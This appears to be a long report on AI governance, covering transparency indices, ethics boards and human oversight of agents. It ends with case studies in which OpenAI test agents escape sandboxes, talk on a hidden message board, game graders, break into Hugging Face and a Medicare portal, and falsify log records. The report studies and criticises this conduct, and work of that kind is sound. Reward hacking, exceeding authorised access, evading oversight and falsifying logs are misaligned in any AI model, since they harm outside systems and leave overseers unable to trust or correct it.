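The 17-point fall in the average exaggerates the decline. The researchers kept only nine indicators unchanged, introduced 55 new ones and made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. Those companies averaged 21.5, and without them the overall average would have been about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

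Some of the decline in the average score occurred because companies disclosed less. AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped publishing its figures for computing power, energy and carbon emissions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. This drop is firmer evidence of a change in attitude than the average score, because it doesn't depend on the choice of indicators.

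The 2025 edition still appears to be the latest. *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), published in the Brazilian business magazine Exame in mid-October, said the index was in its third edition and advised caution about the fall in scores because the criteria had changed.

Some of the same companies score better on other criteria. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions based on the EU's AI Act. The models averaged 64% of the available points. Two models that OpenAI lets anyone download scored 74%, compared with the 35 points out of 100 that OpenAI had earned for o3. The gap may reflect differences in both the models and the questions.

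A high score on the index doesn't mean that a model is safe, fair or works well. A company earns a point for publishing a risk evaluation even if the results are alarming, and for publishing the level of risk it considers unacceptable even if that level is far too high. It can also earn some points by admitting that it lacks the information and naming the firm that has it. Every indicator counts equally, so publishing a chart of the company's teams earns as much credit as publishing a risk evaluation.

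The highest scorers also aren't the companies that build the most capable models. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at $10 million, which is small by frontier standards. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about computing power for the models thought to have used the most.

### Why publication may not justify trust

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that even much fuller disclosure couldn't give outsiders well-founded trust in frontier developers, because many important details are legitimately confidential, interpreting them takes expertise, and the information comes from the company outsiders are trying to judge.

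Confidentiality is sometimes necessary, because a full account of how testers got a model to help with a cyberattack could help an attacker do the same. But companies also withhold information they could safely publish. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing the resources behind its model, while Mistral and Midjourney earned none, and Wan and colleagues attribute much of this variation to the companies' own choices. The comparison is a little unfair to frontier developers, which have more to lose to competitors, and several AI companies have faced copyright lawsuits that discourage them from describing their data. Still, Anthropic and Google, which have cited security as a reason to withhold other information, both disclose how they protect their models from theft.

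Readers without the expertise to understand these documents could rely on independent experts to interpret them, but those experts need to know how a company ran its tests. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts needed to repeat their capability tests, and only IBM did so for its risk tests. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely includes the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad results.

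Companies have reasons to be selective about what they disclose. Of the 13 in the index, 12 published results from tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest this is because impressive capabilities attract customers, while known risks can lead to lawsuits. Employers in New York had a similar reason to withhold bias audits.

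Developers also normally publish a system card when they release a model, but Brundage and colleagues note that a model can cause harm even if the company never offers it to the public. For example, a company might give an unreleased model access to the company's own computers.

They conclude that independent auditors need secure access to confidential information. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from such audits, so the proposal needs careful examination. This possible gain doesn't undermine their case against relying on publication, because the index provides separate evidence of selective disclosure.

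### Rost's six kinds of opacity

Brundage and colleagues think the main problem is that the public sees too little and can't verify what it does see. Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that disclosure would sometimes fail even if the company withheld nothing. He examines six governance arrangements and identifies a different kind of opacity in each.

| Kind of opacity | What prevents oversight | Rost's example | Would disclosure be enough? |
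|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | The owner keeps the system secret | COMPAS in criminal sentencing | Yes |
| Complexity | Reviewers have too much to examine | More than 1,250 AI medical devices authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Partly |
| Regulatory | Standards bodies turn legal values into technical rules with little democratic input | The EU's AI Act | Partly |
| Epistemic | Inspectors have no equivalent of counting nuclear equipment | Nuclear inspections as a model for AI | No |
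| Adversarial | The system recognises a test and changes its behaviour | Evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute | No |
| Self-referential | The company writes, applies and interprets its own rules | Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | No |

Four of these examples come from existing arrangements and show the problem Rost describes: secrecy about COMPAS, the FDA's workload, the EU's reliance on standards bodies, and frontier developers' control over their own commitments. The nuclear example is an analogy, because international inspectors verify nuclear material but no equivalent body inspects AI. Rost is predicting what would go wrong if someone created one.

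The adversarial example combines observation and extrapolation. Rost cites research in which frontier models identified safety tests with nearly 80% accuracy and adjusted their output. This ability, called evaluation awareness, undermines the assumption that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. But his account of the UK institute includes no case of a model misleading its evaluators. He also infers, plausibly, that an evaluator with a model's full internals and training records might still be unable to predict its behaviour.

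Rost's summary also refers to systems "inside the governance process". The example he analyses is of companies governing themselves, though the phrase might suggest AI models that help to govern AI. An AI system that took part in its own oversight would raise further problems, such as whether it reported its faults honestly, but he describes no observed case.

He rated each arrangement himself on six measures, including legitimacy, accountability and the power to correct a system. He is cautious about the overall pattern because the ratings are his own and because the most capable systems in his sample also have some of the weakest institutions, so he can't tell whether capability or weak institutions cause the difficulty. The FDA did poorly on one of the six measures and sentencing on three, even though sentencing software is simpler than many medical devices. A regulator with legal authority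 and experience can therefore make up for some of the difficulty of the technology.

His answer on adversarial opacity is too pessimistic if disclosure includes confidential access for auditors. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, only the teams with such access found the model's hidden goal. Access can't guarantee success against a more capable model, but it gives auditors evidence that doesn't depend on the model behaving naturally during a test.

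### Disclosure as a condition for other oversight

Supporters of documentation can accept most of these criticisms and still defend it, because other forms of oversight often depend on a public record. In New York, for example, state auditors could check the city's enforcement because employers had published their bias audits.

Published information can also help outsiders hold developers to their promises. Most of the large American developers had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy a model. A study by Jennifer Wang and others, cited by Wan and colleagues, found that 11 of the 16 companies that signed the wider set of commitments had published nothing about this one by the end of 2024. The index's researchers then asked companies about it directly, and some responded with new disclosures. In the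 2025 edition, 8 of the 13 companies described their security measures.

The two counts cover different sets of companies, so they don't give a rate of improvement. They also measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from how secure the weights are. But customers and security researchers can now question specific claims, and a company whose weights are stolen will find it harder to deny what it promised.

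A record of past commitments also lets people see when companies weaken them. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, judged that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened theirs, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). *Silent Revision* (2026) is an attempt to measure the changes that frontier developers make to their safety frameworks without disclosing them.

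Public disclosure lets outsiders notice when a developer changes its policies, but it doesn't give them the power to reverse the change. Rost describes Anthropic's May 2025 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company will apply as its models become more capable. Outside observers thought the revision weakened several commitments, and they could say so because the policy was public. But no outside body could require Anthropic to justify the new version or restore the old one.

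## Ethics review boards and the power to stop a project

An ethics review board examines a project while the organisation running it can still change or abandon it. But many boards can only advise, and companies have sometimes ignored their advice.

### Institutional review boards

The model for these boards comes from medical research. After scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, the Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. American regulations known as the Common Rule apply these principles through institutional review boards (IRBs). The rule covers most research on human subjects that federal agencies conduct or fund.

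Researchers submit their study design to an institutional review board (IRB), including what participants will do and any materials they will see. An IRB must have at least five members, according to the US health department's *Unofficial Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). At least one member must be a scientist, one a non-scientist and one a person with no ties to the institution. Members can't help review a project in which they have a conflict of interest, except by providing information.

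The IRB can approve a study, require changes or refuse it, and the research can't begin without approval. Approval takes a majority of the members present, so a tied vote blocks the study. The board has to give written reasons for a refusal and let the researcher respond, but the institution's own officials can't overrule it. After approval, researchers must report proposed changes before making them, and the board reviews riskier studies at least once a year.

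Harm to society at large mostly falls outside this system. Under the regulations, IRBs should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If a university tested face-recognition software on volunteers, its IRB would ask whether they had consented, but not whether a government might use the software to track protesters. Many AI projects never get even this much review, because IRBs don't regard research about an algorithm as human-subjects research (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021, *ESR*). The Common Rule also exempts much research that reuses publicly available information, and it generally doesn't apply to research that companies fund themselves.

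There is a case for this limit, because a board can estimate a drug's risk to 200 volunteers much better than it can predict what strangers will do with a scientific finding. A power to block research because someone might misuse it would also be very broad. But the limit leaves nobody responsible for the harms people most often fear from AI.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Some companies set up their own boards to fill this gap. In 2019 Google announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times a year and publish a summary of its discussions. Employees petitioned to remove two controversial members, another member resigned in protest, and Google closed the council a week after announcing it. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, conclude that choosing the wrong first members can destroy a board.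 The council closed before it could review anything, so nobody learned whether Google would have followed its advice.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, kept its AI ethics board for three years. The company appointed the first members and paid each $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for every meeting they attended. The Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school, provided the staff. Members later said in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) that they influenced some of Axon's decisions, such as not putting face recognition on its body cameras.

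In May 2022, Axon's ethics board voted 8–4 against a pilot of a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot. A week after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop the weapon anyway, for use in schools and other places that might be attacked. The board had never evaluated that use, according to the Policing Project. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged Axon to consult the board before going public, as the board's operating principles required (*Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023).

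Nine of the 12 members resigned, acknowledging that they had always been "advisory only". Axon then stopped work on the drone, according to PBS's *Company halts plans for Taser drone*. The resignations stopped the project after the vote had failed to, but members can only resign once. Axon later set up a new council to comment on a limited number of products, and it bought a company that makes military drones.

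Under the Common Rule's voting procedure, Axon's pilot could not have begun with only four members in support. Axon's board had the same information a Common Rule board would have had and reached a clear decision, but the company had kept the right to ignore it.

### Stanford's review and the power of funding

Stanford University has given an ethics board some leverage over researchers without a new law. In 2020 some of its academics set up the Ethics and Society Review (ESR) to consider the harms that IRBs leave out. Researchers who want a grant from the university's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) must state in writing their project's risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world, and how they will reduce them.

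HAI first decides which proposals deserve funding on scientific merit. At least two academics, one of them from outside the project's field, then read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The full panel discusses the most worrying proposals and may ask the researchers to respond or change their plans. HAI releases the money only after the review is complete, though it keeps the final decision.

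One team proposed sensors to measure stress at work. The researchers recognised that oppressive employers might misuse them, but offered no specific protections. After talking to the panel, they promised to explain the system's privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper about it. The panel supported the grant. These explanations might encourage other engineers to copy the features, but they wouldn't prevent an employer from leaving them out.

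Bernstein and colleagues, several of whom run the review, evaluated its first year. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six large and 35 small. It asked for a response from all six large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. For 26 of the 35 small projects, panellists identified risks that the researchers hadn't mentioned.

The leaders of 23 of the small projects answered a survey. All were willing to go through the review again, and 58% said it had influenced their project's design. If the review influenced none of the 12 projects whose leaders didn't reply, the overall share would be about 38%. In interviews covering 15 of the projects, four researchers could name a specific change they had made, and one said the team might reorganise its whole project around privacy. Another researcher said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected,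 so it was too late to change anything.

These results are self-reported, and some researchers had applied for the grant partly because of the review. The panel may have refused no proposals because it persuaded researchers to fix every serious problem, or because it was reluctant to turn colleagues down. The process has at least proved practical on a larger scale. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals worth over $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024). Bias was a concern in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%.

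Academic conferences have a similar power because they can refuse to publish a paper, but by then the research is finished. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) notes that in 2021 NeurIPS accepted several papers only on condition that their authors addressed ethical concerns, and rejected one on ethical grounds.

| | Who chooses the members | What they see | Does a refusal bind? | What happens after a disagreement |
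|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRB | The institution, under federal rules | The study's design and materials | Yes | The research can't begin |
| Google's council | Google | Nothing before it closed | No | It closed before reviewing anything |
| Axon's board | Axon at first | What Axon showed it | No | Axon went ahead, then stopped after nine members resigned |
| Stanford's ESR | The academics who run it | Grant proposals and risk statements | No, but the money waits for the review | Researchers responded, and the panel supported all 41 first-year proposals |

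### Who decides at frontier developers

A frontier developer doesn't depend on a university grant or a conference, so neither can delay its models. Its own executives normally decide whether to release them.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a Safety Advisory Group of employees examines the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership, which decides. The board of directors' Safety and Security Committee has, on paper, power close to that of an IRB. In commitments to Delaware's attorney general in October 2025, OpenAI confirmed that this committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it.

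Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the version that applied until February 2026, gave the decision to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. Before releasing a model that needed stronger safeguards, they had to share their decision with the directors and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that has no financial stake in the company and elects some of its directors. They did not need approval from either. The directors did have to approve any change to the policy itself, after consulting the trust.

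Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy therefore removes the promise to pause in a close race, when a company is most tempted to take risks and the promise would have mattered most, although a defender can argue that a careful developer that stops alone may simply let a less careful one overtake it. The directors had the authority to refuse the change, which suggests that a formal veto is of little use unless the people who hold it disagree with management.

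By contrast, OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, a month before it was planned, because in internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The case is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a valuable release on safety grounds when no law requires it. It is weaker evidence that a board can stop a release that executives want, because OpenAI's executives may have needed no persuading.

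### The board committees in the White House accord

Six companies have since promised to give their directors a larger role. On 29 September 2026, executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls on the models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board. The committee receives reports from the others and must ensure that the company fixes any problems they find.

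Such a committee would have two advantages over Axon's ethics board. It would hear directly from auditors, and directors, unlike outside advisers, can replace senior managers. Its independence may still be limited. At Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of shareholder votes, so directors who defied him could lose their seats. The committee's duty to make sure the company fixes a problem would also be narrower than a power to hold back a model until it does.

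The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method. The signatories accepted that governments might eventually turn its terms into law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says that a federal task force, announced on 4 October, will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

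The companies met administration officials on 3 December 2026 and agreed to form the internal teams and hire the outside auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Each committee's first task is to review whether its company is complying with the accord.

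### Expertise, information, independence and authority

Lack of expertise explains little of what went wrong at Google or Axon. It could be a bigger problem at a frontier developer, where board members may have to judge test results in biology, cybersecurity and machine learning. Schuett and colleagues note that people with the right knowledge are scarce and that few of them can work on a board full-time.

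Access to information is harder to secure because it conflicts with a board's independence. An external board depends largely on what the company chooses to share. Axon's board, for example, voted on a police pilot without knowing about the plan for schools. Employees on an internal board can learn more from their colleagues, but management can disband the board or punish its members. Schuett and colleagues suggest combining information from sources such as internal auditors, whistleblowers and outside experts. Some members could also attend a project team's meetings.

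To protect a board's independence, they recommend that a company should fund the board indirectly and shouldn't be able to remove members because of their decisions. Their example is Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether posts should stay on Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the board several years in advance through a trust, and the board's annual budget is $20 million.

Axon's board most clearly lacked authority, which companies have been reluctant to give up. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues found only one ethics board that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, and it could overrule Meta only on content. They propose that a developer sign a contract giving a separate organisation the legal right to enforce its own decisions. The company's directors might be able to override a decision, but only with as large a majority as the ethics board had. Even this would be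 weaker than an IRB's veto, because a developer that broke the contract might only have to pay a penalty. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept such an arrangement.

A board's voting rule can matter as much as its legal status. Suppose a 12-member board needs a two-thirds majority, or eight votes, to block a release. If seven members object, the company can go ahead. If the company instead needs a majority in favour, as researchers do under the Common Rule, the other five votes aren't enough. The stricter rule will sometimes delay a useful product because members couldn't agree, but that is probably acceptable for a system that could cause a disaster.

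Schuett and colleagues don't expect even a well-designed board to be enough. They see it as an extra layer of defence that mostly supports or duplicates work done elsewhere in the company. The board could also do harm if other teams assessed risks less carefully because they expected it to catch their mistakes.

### Risks that arise before release

A board that reviews only finished models can miss harm that occurs earlier. Schuett and colleagues call deployment a decisive moment, because a company can still stop if it finds faults it can't fix. But Infosecurity Magazine notes that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from test environments and gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Refusing to release a model can't prevent accidents during testing. A developer may also use a powerful model internally for months before deciding whether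 to sell it.

In *AI Ethics 2.0*, a 2026 editorial about AI agents in healthcare, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby argue that one-time approval can't govern AI systems that update continuously. They want hospitals to have permanent bodies that can approve a system, attach conditions, suspend it or withdraw it. Only 18% of American health systems have an AI governance strategy that covers the whole organisation, so most would have to build much of this from scratch. Such a body could protect the hospital's patients, but it would have no say over how the developer trained the model.

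The developer's own board would need to act earlier. IRBs are a useful precedent because they approve research before it starts and review it as it continues. A developer could need its board's approval to begin a large training run, to let employees use the resulting model and to release it to the public. It could agree with the board in advance which test results would stop the work at any stage.

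A board that meets only twice a year, as Axon's did, couldn't do this. Even a full-time board might be too slow if a model did something dangerous in the middle of a training run. The Common Rule lets researchers depart from an approved plan without waiting for the IRB when they need to remove an immediate hazard to a participant. An AI developer could similarly let its engineers stop a training run at once, and require the board's approval before they restart it.

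## Human oversight and responsibility when AI agents act

An engineer can halt a dangerous training run only if she notices the danger, and somebody has to answer for the damage if she doesn't. In the FAccT agenda, these are questions of human oversight and accountability. Both ideas developed around software that produces a score for a person to use, but AI agents act without waiting for a person. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government website and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both incidents left detailed records of what people knew and when they acted.

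### Accountability as a relation

The political scientist Mark Bovens defined accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which might be a court, a regulator or a parliament, can question the actor and pass judgment, and the actor may then face consequences. By this definition, a company that publishes a frank report on its own mistake isn't accountable for it unless somebody can question the report and penalise the company.

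When an employer uses a hiring score, responsibility is fairly easy to trace. An applicant rejected partly because of her score can take the employer to court. She may never learn about the software, and the employer and its supplier may blame each other, but a judge can start with the employer's decision to reject her.

Suppose a small manufacturer asks an AI agent to find a cheaper supplier of packaging. One company trained the underlying model, another wrote the software that turns it into an agent, and a third rents out the computers it runs on. The agent uses a search service, the manufacturer's email and several suppliers' websites. At step 140 of 300, it finds a former employee's password in an old email. At step 212, it uses the password to enter a supplier's private portal and copies the prices another customer pays.

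| | Hiring score | Purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The employer, and perhaps the software's supplier | The manufacturer, the agent's maker or the model's developer |
| Conduct | One score and one rejection | 300 steps, two of which matter, and no person chose either |
| Affected person | The applicant | Another customer, who has never heard of the agent |
| Forum | A court or regulator where the applicant lives | Possibly courts in several countries |

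A court could still hold the manufacturer liable, but it would have to collect evidence from several companies. As Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Visibility into AI Agents*, the company operating an agent can generally see everything the agent does, while a tool provider sees only the requests it receives. In this example, the supplier would see an ordinary login with a valid password.

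### What an overseer needs

A person can correct a system only if she has enough time, relevant information, the competence to recognise an error and the authority to act on it. Time is especially scarce when she oversees an agent. If the purchasing agent asks for approval 200 times a day, reviewing each request for two minutes takes its overseer 6 hours and 40 minutes, so the agent may save her little or no work. At ten seconds each, she finishes in about 33 minutes but is unlikely to notice whose password the agent is using.

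Even people with time and expertise often follow bad automated advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and others had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 45%.

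Other evidence is more encouraging. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and others, 2020) studied the child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County after a technical fault had caused its software to display some incorrect risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong. They could compare the score with the call itself and other records, which many overseers can't do.

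Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviews 41 such policies. Green argues that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt flawed software, because officials can point to the human who is supposed to catch its errors. He would shift the burden from the individual overseer to the agency, which would have to justify using an algorithm at all, and produce evidence that its form of oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the plan.

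The overseer may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little practice flying by hand at high altitude suddenly had to do so. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, although the automation had helped create the conditions for them.

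Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

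Together, these articles cover information, competence and authority, but they barely address time and don't set a minimum rate at which overseers must catch errors. Overseers who are aware of automation bias may still succumb to it. A company could therefore train its staff and install a stop button without knowing whether anyone would press it when they should.

### Early work on agents at FAccT

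FAccT researchers considered the problem before agents were in wide use. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, a paper for the June 2023 conference, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) treated agency as a matter of degree. They listed four characteristics that increase it:

- Underspecification: people give the system a goal without telling it how to reach the goal.
- Directness of impact: the system affects the world without a person in between.
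- Goal-directedness: the system acts as if it had a particular measurable objective.
- Long-term planning: the system makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

A person who uses a search engine for a literature review still chooses and reads the papers. A system that takes only the topic and returns the finished review has more agency, and its user has less chance to notice what it left out.

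Chan and colleagues disagreed with scholars who held that designers fully control what their systems do. They also anticipated the objection that describing software as an agent absolves people of responsibility, and answered that an employer can be liable for harm its employee causes. A system can likewise have considerable agency while its makers remain fully responsible for what it does.

Research like this, which applies AI ethics concerns to the capabilities that worry safety researchers, was unusual. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields and placed 95.4% in a category for work that doesn't engage with the other field.

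"Visibility into AI Agents" (2024) proposed three ways to see what agents are doing. An agent identifier shows a website or another agent that it is dealing with an AI agent, and perhaps which one. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, so that someone can intervene. An activity log keeps a record for later investigation. In the packaging example, an identifier could have shown the supplier that software was using a person's password, a monitor could have stopped the login, and the other customer's lawyer could have used a log to find step 212.

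Each measure has drawbacks. A detailed log of an agent's work, for example, also records its user's life or business in detail. Chan and colleagues also worried that the measures could concentrate power in the companies that would hold these data, so they recommended more research before anyone adopted the measures. They noted that monitoring might not be enough when an agent starts other agents to do parts of its task, because anyone who wants to stop it has to find those too.

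By 2026, developers had adopted parts of all three proposals. For example, in 2025 OpenAI began signing its ChatGPT agent's web requests so that websites could verify where they came from. It also monitored its internal coding agents and kept extensive records of what its models did. But the company's experience in 2026 showed large gaps in these measures, especially for agents it was still testing.

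### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated environments without direct internet access, but let them download software through a shared internal service. The agents used that service to exchange messages and eventually to reach the internet.

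The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August 2026 gives this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet during training | An internal team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the shared service | An alert led responders to the test and the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop |
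| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | Responders found the takeover, rebuilt the service and let testing resume |
| 8–13 July | Set up a new message board, reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI didn't detect the attack |
| 16–20 July | Took over more of OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its agents on 20 July |

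OpenAI invited two employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

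Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and they were looking for ways to trick the software that would score them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this software worked. Agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the others.

No employee ordered the attack, and it is hard to identify a single agent that decided on it. One agent gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often passed work on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. But it wasn't in charge of the whole group, and other coordinators became more active once the attack began.

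These findings have limits. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove confidential information from the report. The investigators had six days on site and too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse it. METR says this model made errors that the investigators didn't notice for some time, and METR doesn't rule out that the model misled them. However, OpenAI's own investigation supports the central facts, and Hugging Face had found signs of the attack independently.

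### Which tools would have helped

Bias audits and explanation requirements would not have helped prevent the intrusion, because the agents weren't making decisions about individuals. Documentation could have removed one of its causes. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. A datasheet that flagged them as possibly unsolvable would have given OpenAI a reason to leave them out, though someone would still have had to read it and act. A system card wouldn't have warned outsiders, because the main model was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

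Clearer instructions might have helped more. In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents could become over 100 times less likely to compromise its infrastructure if they ran with the software and standing instructions it uses for ChatGPT. These results are preliminary, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe. Developers will also still need secure test environments, because they will want to know what a model can do without such restraints.

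The best chance for human oversight came on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. The responders had discovered the message board and had time to act, and the company could have stopped the test. But the responders seem to have lacked a reason to treat the agents' behaviour as dangerous in itself rather than as an oddity of a hacking test. The leaders responsible for incident response still hadn't grasped the significance of the message board when testing resumed on 7 July. A review board with the power to approve the restart would have helped only if somebody had told it about the messages.

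OpenAI has since changed what staff should do when they are unsure. Its new system aims to notify them within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June the test continued because nobody saw a sufficient reason to stop it. Staff should now pause a similar test unless they have a sufficient reason to continue. This helps when time is short and protects the person on call, who no longer has to justify interrupting expensive work on a suspicion. Without that protection, she would be an obvious candidate for Elish's moral crumple zone.

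People couldn't have followed the agents' conversation unaided. The agents sent 70,000 messages in five days, and someone who spent 30 seconds on each would need about 583 hours, or nearly 15 working weeks, to read them. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring, but that developers can design them to record their own activity automatically. Overseers therefore need software to select what they review, and its mistakes carry over into their review.

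All three of the measures that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 bear on the case:

- Many of the agents' workloads used the same credentials for the shared service, which made it harder to tell them apart. Separate identifiers would have helped investigators to trace each action, and separate permissions could have limited what one agent's discovery was worth to the rest.
- OpenAI's monitoring of chains of thought had focused on coding by its employees' agents, not on research tests. The company says its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI designed the system knowing what had happened.
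- Logs made it possible to reconstruct the attack. They weren't wholly reliable, because about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained commands whose records agents had falsified. The falsifications METR found were small experiments, but they are a good reason to keep logs where agents can't reach them.

Identifiers work only when an agent uses the channel that carries them. An agent can identify itself by signing its requests on one website, then use a stolen password on the next. Hugging Face would also have learned little from an identifier about an attack that came through other companies' services. The two companies confirmed the connection by comparing the credentials the agents had taken.

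Once they had done so, it was easy to establish who was responsible, because OpenAI had trained the models, set up the test environment and run the agents. The case therefore doesn't show what would happen if several companies had shared those roles, as in the packaging example.

It was harder to find a forum, because METR's investigators could ask questions and publish their conclusions but had no power to penalise OpenAI. The agreed questions also did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI's remedies would work. METR has called for fuller investigations that cover the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. These investigations could take weeks or months.

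### The Medicare portal and late notice

About three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another of OpenAI's internal agents was researching medical spending in Australia on a website that publishes statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. When the site blocked its access to some information, the agent got around the restriction and read both public and non-public files. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

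The more serious complaint was about how long OpenAI took to report the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from emails and messages that the government released to parliament, with all dates in Australian time. The agent entered the site on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after searching the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September.

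OpenAI told the Australians about the Medicare breach 83 days after it happened. For about the first 54 days, the company may not have known what its agent had done, which is understandable given the size of the search. The remaining 29 days are much harder to justify. During that period, on 26 August, OpenAI published its report on Hugging Face, which promised clearer rules about who decides when to notify affected parties. By then it had already documented the Medicare breach but hadn't told the Australians.

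Services Australia was slow too. OpenAI had emailed a public inbox for security tips, where staff first saw the message about 35 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator didn't hear about the breach until nine days after the email. The agency also hadn't noticed the intrusion on its own, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

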